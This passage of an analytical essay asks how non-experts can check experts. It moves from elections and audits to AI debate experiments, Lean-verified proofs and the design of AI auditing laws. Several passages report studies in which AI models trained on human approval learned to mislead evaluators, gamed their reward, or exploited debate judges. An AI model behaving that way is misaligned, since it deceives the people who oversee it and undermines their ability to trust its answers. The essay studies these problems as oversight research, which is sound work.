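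The enlistment scores measure what men could do at about 18 and leave out most women. They also do not show that voters recognised ability. Swedes vote mainly for party lists, and list position largely determines who gets a seat, so most of the choosing was done by party members, who had often worked with the candidates for years. The result also counts against any strong form of the theory that proportional systems give parties little reason to nominate good people.

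Party leaders who can recognise talent do not always want talented colleagues. In 1993 the Swedish Social Democrats began to alternate men and women on their candidate lists. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, Besley and colleagues (2017) measured politicians' competence by how much they earned compared with similar people. They found that the party's male politicians became more competent where the rule brought in the most women, largely because mediocre male leaders resigned. These leaders had apparently protected their own positions by surrounding themselves with other mediocre men.

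### What voters do with an audit

Voters who cannot judge a candidate in advance may still punish one who fails. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery, auditing their use of federal money and publishing the results. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied mayors who could stand for re-election in October 2004. Some towns' audits were published before the vote and others' after it. A lottery decided which, so the two groups of towns should otherwise have been alike.

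Publishing an audit before the election lowered the chance of re-election for mayors with two corruption violations by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points in towns with a local radio station. In those towns, a published audit helped honest mayors, presumably because voters had expected worse. Corruption is not the same as incompetence, though, and many corrupt mayors were still re-elected.

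Later trials were much less encouraging. The Metaketa initiative coordinated experiments so that researchers could pool the results. In each one, researchers gave voters information about their politicians' performance shortly before an election. *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019) combined six trials from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. On average, neither good nor bad news about politicians changed how people voted.

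One of these trials took place in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, where Boas, Hidalgo and Melo used flyers to tell voters whether an official audit court had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. In *Norms versus Action* (2019), they report that voters severely punished an imaginary mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but did not punish their real mayor for the same thing. Voters disapproved of rejected accounts but were still willing to support a mayor who had opened a clinic or whose party they had always supported.

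The flyers may also have failed because they reached people one at a time. A radio report reaches a whole town at once, so neighbours discuss it and rival candidates repeat it. Enríquez and colleagues (2024), in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, tested this in Mexico with Facebook advertisements about irregular spending by local governments. In targeted areas, governing parties with a clean or nearly clean record gained 6 to 7 percentage points. The effect was larger in towns where the campaign targeted 80% of voters than where it targeted 20%. Publicity may therefore explain much of the difference between the 2004 audits and the Metaketa trials, though the trials also differed in the kind of information and who delivered it.

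### Elected and appointed officials

Voters can also leave the choice to people they have elected. Some California cities elect their treasurer, who manages the city's cash and debts, while in others the council or a city manager appoints one. Whalley (2013), in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers*, compared what these cities paid to borrow. Cities that choose to appoint might simply be better run, so he also looked at cities that held referendums on switching to an appointed treasurer, because whether a close vote passes or fails is partly luck. He estimated that appointing the treasurer lowered a city's borrowing costs by 13% to 23%.

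The appointed treasurers may have been more skilled, since a council can look for candidates far beyond the city, while an elected treasurer has to live there. They may also have been freer to ignore political pressure. Either way, the result is poor evidence for epistocracy, because elected councillors or their managers chose these treasurers, and in the referendums ordinary voters decided whether to let them do so.

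Evidence about judges points the other way. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2010), in *Professionals or Politicians*, compared elected and appointed judges on the highest courts of American states. Other courts cited the appointed judges' opinions more often, which suggests higher quality. But elected judges wrote many more opinions, enough, the researchers estimated, to make up for the small difference in quality, and they did not seem any less independent. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and in an important case the quality of an opinion may matter more than how many opinions a judge writes.

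It is easier to tell whether someone is managing a city's borrowing well than whether someone is a good judge. Everyone in a city wants it to borrow at a low interest rate, and the council can compare its rate with those of neighbouring cities. People want several things from a judge and disagree about how to rank them, so a governor appointing one has no similar figure to compare.

### Avoiding the worst and finding the best

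Choosing one of ten candidates at random avoids the worst 90% of the time and finds the best 10% of the time. A democracy that rarely elects its worst candidates has therefore not shown much skill. A fairer test is whether people can identify the worst candidate more reliably than they can identify the best.

People can probably identify the least competent more reliably than the most competent, but the evidence is thinner than Dunning's remark suggests, because none of these studies compared how well the same people did at both. Burgman's experts failed to identify the most accurate people in the room, but the study did not report whether they could identify the least accurate. Brazilian voters removed some corrupt mayors, but they and the Mexican voters also rewarded honest ones. The best reason to expect a difference comes from the marking example. Bad work often breaks rules that everyone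 knows, while outstanding work can differ from average work in ways that only a skilled person sees as an improvement.

The people who chose well had mostly seen results, or relied on someone who had. Swedish party members had watched candidates at work, and Californian councils could look up what their city paid in interest. The voters looking at photographs had seen no results. Students had seen a lot of their teachers but not the results that mattered, which came a year later in a course taught by someone else.

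Even clear results made little difference when people had reasons to ignore them. Mediocre Swedish party leaders knew their colleagues well and still kept better ones out, and voters in Pernambuco had the court's verdict on their mayor. People who want to choose the best person but cannot see the candidates' past results can test the candidates, as Burgman recommends, provided that someone already has the right answers.

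## Can non-experts check an expert's work when they are helped?

Non-experts who had help judging an answer might not need to judge the person who gives it. A driver who could see for herself that her brake pads had worn thin, for example, would not need to know whether her mechanic was honest or skilled. Some of Wentworth's readers hoped for this kind of help with AI alignment. Researchers have tested it mostly with AI models as the experts, because they expect that people will have to supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves.

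The best-studied method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two experts or AI models try to persuade a less knowledgeable judge of opposite answers to a question, and the judge picks one. Goldman's novice watches experts argue to learn which of them knows more, but when two copies of the same AI model debate, neither knows more, so the judge can only choose between their answers. Proponents of debate hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose.

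Suppose a bookkeeper says that 1,000 receipts add up to £52,310, and a rival says the total is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add them all up. The rival asks the bookkeeper for the totals of the first 500 receipts and the last 500, and picks the half whose total is wrong. The rival then splits that half the same way, and so on. After ten rounds, one receipt is left, and the judge only has to read that one. This method always lets a competent rival show that a false total is wrong, without letting any rival do the same to a true one.

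This works because addition, unlike most expert arguments, divides neatly into parts that the judge can check. In most of the experiments below, the debaters exchanged short speeches and the judge weighed the whole exchange.

### Judges who had not read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of an AI model, which could read the story, debated for three rounds, each arguing for a different answer. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text.

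Judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser were right 78% of the time. The researchers made this adviser defend the wrong answer in half the cases. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

In tests with AI judges, the researchers also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. A likely reason is that an opponent can challenge a debater's lie, while nobody contradicts a lone adviser.

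The judges in this experiment lacked only the text, and could understand the story as well as anyone once they saw the right passage. They were also practised, since Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21. They could also rely on the marked quotations. Without these, the researchers acknowledge, a debater could have made up a different story in which its answer was right. A patient, by contrast, may not know whether a genuine quotation from a medical journal supports the treatment.

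### Judges who lacked the knowledge

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a harder case. They asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half accepted mainstream science on the disease and half were sceptical of it. AI debate raised their accuracy by about seven percentage points, while a single AI adviser left it roughly unchanged. The single adviser did most harm when it wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, because about half of them gave it up. Sceptics became more accurate with both kinds of help, and the extra gain from debate could have been due to chance.

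*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim.

| Experiment | What judges lacked | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
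|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The text of a story | 88% (60% unaided) | 78% (60% unaided) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of COVID-19 research | 70% (63% before) | 60% (61% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of an unfamiliar subject | 58% (41% before) | 49% (51% before) |

The last experiment shows the largest gain among judges who lacked knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. There were two possible answers, so if the debate had only confused the judges and they had guessed, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The 58% they reached is hard to distinguish from guessing with roughly a hundred judges in each condition. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65% when the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing, which fits the earlier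 point that discussion can make people share mistakes.

Confident judges were more reliable in both Khan's and Carro's experiments. In Khan's, where people judged debates about stories, about two-thirds of judges were at least 75% sure, and they were right 94% of the time. In Carro's, only about 28% of judges were at least 85% sure, and even they were right only 75% of the time. At those rates, an official who acted only on confident verdicts would have few to act on, and a quarter of them would be wrong.

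Debate also has a weakness when both answers are wrong, because the two debaters may have no reason to mention a third. None of these three experiments tested this, since one of the two answers was always right, whereas someone choosing between two diagnoses does not know that either is right.

Judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts about nine percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

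### When checking is worse than deferring

Good doctors and good AI models are usually right, so an adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor stand-in for them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic case. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and let them question an AI model. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. It answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

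On their own, the participants were right 55% of the time. With the model's help they reached 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. The arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

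A simple calculation shows why the checkers lost. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the checker accepts a share *h* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means picking the right one, so the checker is right with probability *ah* + (1 − *a*)*r*. This beats accepting everything only if

*r* > *a*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *a*).

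In the experiment, participants reached the right verdict on 72 of the 192 wrong answers, so *r* was about 38%. Given the overall score, this implies that they accepted about 82% of the right answers. To break even, they needed to reject more than half of the wrong ones. Breaking even gets harder as the AI gets more accurate. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical checker who wrongly rejects just 5% of right answers.

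| AI is right | Wrong answers the checker must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

A layperson who overrules a very good expert will usually make things worse, as Hardwig would expect. She can still be useful if she sends doubtful answers to another expert rather than overruling them. A false alarm then takes extra time but does not replace a right answer with a wrong one. But she has to find that other expert, which means judging a person and not only the work.

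### When criticism helps a weak judge

The clearest evidence on judges who lack only skill comes from AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The judges had all the information they needed but were worse than the stronger model at solving the problems. In the debates, another copy of the stronger model said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

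Hearing critiques of an answer helped judges in three of the five pairs of models that the researchers tested. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the model that had written the answer. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of trusting them. In the two pairs where debate failed, neither condition held. Five pairs are too few to show how much each condition matters. But the second makes sense, because a judge who can't test an objection such as "this program fails when the list is empty" still has to decide whether to trust the critic.

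Carro and colleagues found similarly uneven results when AI models judged their debates. GPT-5.2's score rose from 85% to 90%, while that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Apparently, a judge can be too weak to benefit from the arguments. The human judges improved, so this doesn't settle how weak a human judge can be before the arguments stop helping.

### Answers that win approval

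Training an AI model on people's ratings can teach it to be convincing instead of correct, as Wentworth feared for alignment research. In early experiments on answering questions and writing programs, Wen and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) found that models they trained for human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when the answer was wrong.

They also rewarded a model only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. This model was right more often, but evaluators' approval barely rose and sometimes fell. When it answered questions, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. In these experiments, approval was a poor measure of correctness whether the model was trained for approval or for correctness. The models are old, but a model rewarded for approval still gets no extra reward for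 being right in ways the evaluator cannot see.

An opponent can make such persuasion harder. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained by debating gamed their reward less than models trained in the standard way on an AI's ratings. However, Carro and colleagues mention a study of mathematical reasoning in which debaters still learned to exploit the judge, even though accuracy improved.

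People who ask an AI model a medical or legal question usually hear only one side. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed laypeople answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online platform and others by GPT-3. Physicians had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Without knowing the source, participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the less accurate ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. Another group, asked whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, was right about half the time.

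Preferring the AI's answers was not clearly a mistake, since physicians who did not know the source of the answers rated the AI's about as accurate as the doctors'. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from 2026, likewise found that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians', and that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in the AI answers. Worryingly, though, laypeople accepted the worse AI answers almost as readily as the better ones.

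Newer evidence is more favourable to laypeople. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people about 15 pieces of chatbot advice on five common health problems. On average, 75% of participants rated a piece of accurate advice as accurate, and 23% rated a piece of inaccurate advice as accurate. A participant's approval should therefore more than triple the odds that the advice is accurate. In the GPT-3 study, approval of an AI answer raised those odds by only about a tenth.

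The two studies used different kinds of error, which may explain much of the gap. GPT-3's errors were ordinary failures, whereas Denecke and Gabarron had an AI system write deliberately inaccurate advice, which may be easier to spot. They also labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician's help. Their participants did best on a familiar complaint, heartburn, where only 11% accepted the bad advice, compared with 36% for a headache with disturbed vision.

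Legal advice can also read well and be wrong. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on an AI model's advice than on lawyers', though the experiment did not establish that the lawyers' advice was better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models took a written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised their style and language but gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. Models have improved since, but attorneys who reviewed chatbot conversations for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) still found the legal advice often poor and sometimes dangerous, and newer chatbots gave significantly more legal advice. One worry was that people with a good immigration case would give up without speaking to a lawyer and might never learn that the advice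 was bad.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes rely on a result without trusting its author. A mathematician or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before, however confident the author seems or elegant the explanation is.

For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by its AI that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so as to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination can take 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed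 it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that OpenAI's proof came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

A reader has to trust the checking program, which anyone can run, but she doesn't have to know how the AI found the proof or whether OpenAI is honest. She must also judge whether the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement. Here it should mean, in effect, that for every number *ε* above zero there is an algorithm that solves *every* 3-SAT problem in at most about 2^(*εn*) steps.

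A small change in wording would make the statement trivial. "For every 3-SAT problem there is a fast algorithm that solves it" is true because, for any single problem, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Lean would accept a proof of that version too. The definition of a step also matters, because if a machine could multiply numbers of any length in one step, a few steps could involve an enormous amount of work.

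Two announcements about P and NP show that the label "machine-verified" doesn't guarantee that a claim has been proved. *Reservoir's p_ne_np*, a listing in an index of Lean software, describes a machine-verified proof that P does not equal NP. Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, announces the opposite. They can't both be right, and the question is still open. According to the listing, its proof has no gaps but rests on two axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Some axioms are standard in Lean, but an author can also add the hardest part of an argument as an axiom, and Lean will then accept whatever follows from it. A reader therefore has to check the axioms as well as the theorem.

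Experts do make such checks. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and within a week the company Logical Intelligence used AI to translate the argument into Lean. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes reading the translation with a colleague. They confirmed that it correctly derives the counterexample from a deep theorem of number theory, which it assumes without proof. Someone who read only the headline might have thought that Lean had checked that theorem too.

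This kind of reading still takes expertise, but much less than following the proof does. For a later release of results with Lean proofs, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. Because the statements are short, many people can read them independently, and they are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. A layperson still has to rely on some of these people, but for a smaller and easier task.

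Most claims about AI safety have no formal statement to read. A programmer can state exactly what it means for a program never to read outside its own memory, and may be able to prove that a given program never does, but nobody has an equally exact statement of "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon". Whether an answer helps depends on what the user already knows, and several answers that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together.

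A developer could prove a narrower claim, for instance that the model never prints any of 10,000 listed phrases. A computer could check the proof perfectly, but a user could still get the same information in other words. Wentworth's client, who wanted seven perpendicular lines, also asked for the wrong thing. Someone who understands the danger has to decide whether the narrower claim is close enough to the one that matters, and a non-expert has to decide whether to trust that person.

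## Who should choose, pay and license AI auditors?

A non-expert who has to rely on someone else's word about an AI model wants that person, at least, to have no reason to distort the truth. In most industries, though, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution control board of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in India, to test what happens when the company does neither.

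### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured what the factory released into the air and water, and sent the results to the factory and the state's pollution control board. Every audit team needed people with degrees in chemistry, biology and two kinds of engineering, and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

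Even so, factories, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some people said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). At these prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

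The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers and the board changed the rules for two years:

1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the draw.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
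4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of punishment by the board.

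Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports with its own reports under the other rules. Much of the difference therefore came from the contract, so a factory's neighbours would have done better to check how the auditor was contracted than to try to find out which auditors were honest.

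Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also explain why each change depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business despite the checks. If the pool paid well but nobody checked the work, an auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have to skimp on it.

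Even a one-in-five chance of a check is a strong deterrent, because an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that the colleges will repeat at least one of them. One mismatch proves little, because pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor whose readings are always lower than the colleges' will stand out.

### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Richer countries with older regulators have had similar trouble. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid agencies to rate those bonds and could shop around for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by bundles of loans. The agency's internal monitoring team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later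 downgrades. So the agency had people who could judge the securities fairly well, but its published ratings did not fully reflect what they knew.

They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Shopping around for ratings can mislead people even if every rater is honest. If an honest rater wrongly approves 20% of bad bonds, an issuer that privately consults three raters and publishes only the most favourable opinion will get 49% of its bad bonds approved (1 − 0.8³), assuming the raters' errors are independent. An AI developer that hired three evaluators under confidentiality agreements could likewise publish only the most favourable evaluation. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies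 to agree to charge upfront, so that their fees would not depend on whether the issuer liked the result. An AI regulator could also require developers to disclose every evaluation they commission.

Some people expect reputation to keep auditors honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, points out that a single fraud can destroy an auditing firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen. Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Enron collapsed the next year, and Andersen soon followed.

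The threat of collapse did not make Andersen careful enough with Enron, though markets can hardly punish a firm more severely. One likely reason is that the partners who handled the account gained most from keeping it, while employees worldwide shared the loss. Andersen lost its reputation only because Enron failed so visibly. An AI auditor who approves a dangerous model may keep a good reputation for years if nobody happens to misuse the model.

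After Enron, Congress created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies went on choosing and paying their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

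### The laws of 2026

The Californian laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests by its headline that developers must now have an audit, but the legal summary published by Mondaq explains that neither law requires one. (A separate law, SB 1119, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.)

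Under AB 1405, the registration law, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must also turn down work if an interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must describe the limitations of each report and keep the records for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

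SB 813, which creates the IVO credential, gives developers a reason to pay for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Nine days later, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which sped up both laws. The state agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The deadline for opening the auditor registry is less certain, because Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027.

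These rules resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. There, too, auditors needed official approval and could lose it for false reports, but the company under audit chose and paid them. Californian auditors may be less likely to invent results, since they must keep their evidence for ten years and could face action by the attorney general. But an auditor can be lenient without inventing anything, such as by choosing easy tests or describing a serious problem mildly.

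Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the idea behind SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. The government would set standards for results, licensed organisations would compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies would opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Competition usually helps buyers get what they want, and the buyer of an audit may want a cheap, clean report. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Licensing can prevent this only if the state notices which auditors are lenient.

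Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires developers of the most powerful models to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for accessing information and publishing the results. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license AI auditors. The study may lead to a bill in early 2027.

Voluntary audits will tend to miss the companies that most need them, because those companies have the most to hide. Compulsory audits have a different weakness. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they need an assessment only to satisfy the law. Audits should probably still be compulsory when the danger is to the public, because a minimal audit is better than none.

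Congress is considering a national system in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on in July. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) sets out two kinds of audit. For one, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

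Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The bill calls these auditors IVOs too, but the Department of Commerce would license them, not California. The auditor would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the report. The developer would still choose which licensed auditor to hire.

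To encourage accuracy, the bill would revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems, but it also rewards them for listing every conceivable fault, and officials could then miss the serious ones.

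The bill protects auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Few firms would audit without some protection, because they could face a billion-dollar claim over a model they did not build. But under this bill, a merely careless auditor would risk only its licence and reputation.

### Should the state assign auditors?

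AI auditors already describe the kind of pressure that the Gujarat experiment removed. The Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. These accounts suggest that changing who pays auditors would not be enough to remove the pressure, because an evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs access to its models. Neither account shows that anyone has falsified a finding.

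Suppose 30 companies would fail an honest audit. Eight of the ten available auditors are honest, and the other two pass everyone. If the state assigns auditors at random, about 24 of the 30 companies fail. If the companies choose their auditors and know which ones are lenient, all 30 can pass.

| | Companies that pass | Share of those that deserve to pass |
|---|---|---|
| State assigns auditors at random | 76 | 92% |
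| Companies choose their auditors | 100 | 70% |

In the second case, a pass is no evidence that a company deserved it, since 70% of the companies would have deserved one anyway. Most of the auditors are honest, but this makes no difference because the bad companies never hire the honest ones.

Newsom's September order also asked for expert advice on stronger rules. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", appeared in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting California's emergency services office and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the four experts: two professors who study the governance of technology, a former acting head of the White House science office and a former Google and Twitter executive.

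The report recommends that California set binding safety standards and require developers of advanced models to undergo independent testing throughout development and use. Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise. They would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. These recommendations are not binding unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, makes them law.

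| Feature | Gujarat experiment | California's November report | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | State officials, if the state adopts the suggestion | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | Developers, with a surcharge on the fees | The developer |
| Who checks the work | Colleges repeat 20% of readings unannounced | Regulators see unredacted findings | Officials can order a further assessment to validate findings |
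| What accuracy earns | Higher pay in the second year | Keeping the licence, if expertise and independence hold up | Keeping the licence, if verified models prove safe enough |

California's suggestion comes closest to the Gujarat design on the choice of auditor, but officials would assign auditors instead of drawing them at random. An official who wants to please a large employer could send it a lenient auditor, and one who dislikes the company could send a harsh one. Anyone can check that a public lottery was fair, so a random draw would reduce how much people have to trust both the regulator and the auditor.

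The pool of auditors may be small. If there were only five, and a developer expected to meet each of them again every few years, it would have some reason to seek favour with them all. Auditors may also hope for jobs with developers. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor, but only the general rule on conflicts of interest covers those who hope to move the other way, and such hopes are hard to detect.

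The November report's payment scheme differs from the Gujarat design. Its surcharge would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, and developers would apparently still pay the auditors' fees. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A compulsory levy would be safer than a voluntary pool, because a company that disliked its last audit could stop contributing to a voluntary pool.

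The fee is harder to set for AI audits than it was for factory audits in Gujarat. Each audit there took about three days on site and measured the same pollutants, so one price could cover nearly every factory. AI audits vary much more, so a flat fee would encourage auditors to stop early on the most complicated models. An hourly fee would encourage them to go on too long.

Repeat checks may be the most valuable part of the design to copy. There are few enough leading developers that a regulator could repeat part of every audit, rather than checking only a fifth of them. Developers would have to keep a copy of the exact version of the model the auditor tested, since a later version might behave differently. If the first team reported that a model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks and the second found 40%, officials would know that something had gone wrong, even if they didn't understand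 how the hacking worked.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier. The colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution directly, so an auditor whose readings matched theirs was usually right. But two teams judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate can only compare opinions. If an auditor's pay depends on agreeing with the second team, an auditor who notices a danger that most others overlook will lose money by reporting it. Payments for accuracy should therefore cover only results that another team can measure again.

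The obvious American candidate to carry out the checks is the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says that observers of all political views regard it as understaffed and short of resources. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could tell the developer to obtain the extra assessment, and the developer might then be able to influence who did it.

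In a September letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested a partial substitute. They want each company to admit several evaluation groups and give them full control over what they publish and the same access as its own safety staff. Having several groups would help if a group that kept quiet about a problem was embarrassed when another reported it. But if the company chose all the groups, they might all keep quiet for the same reason, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

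### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. The same month, Newsom's order asked experts to consider requiring leading developers to have an IVO on site to carry out regular audits, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

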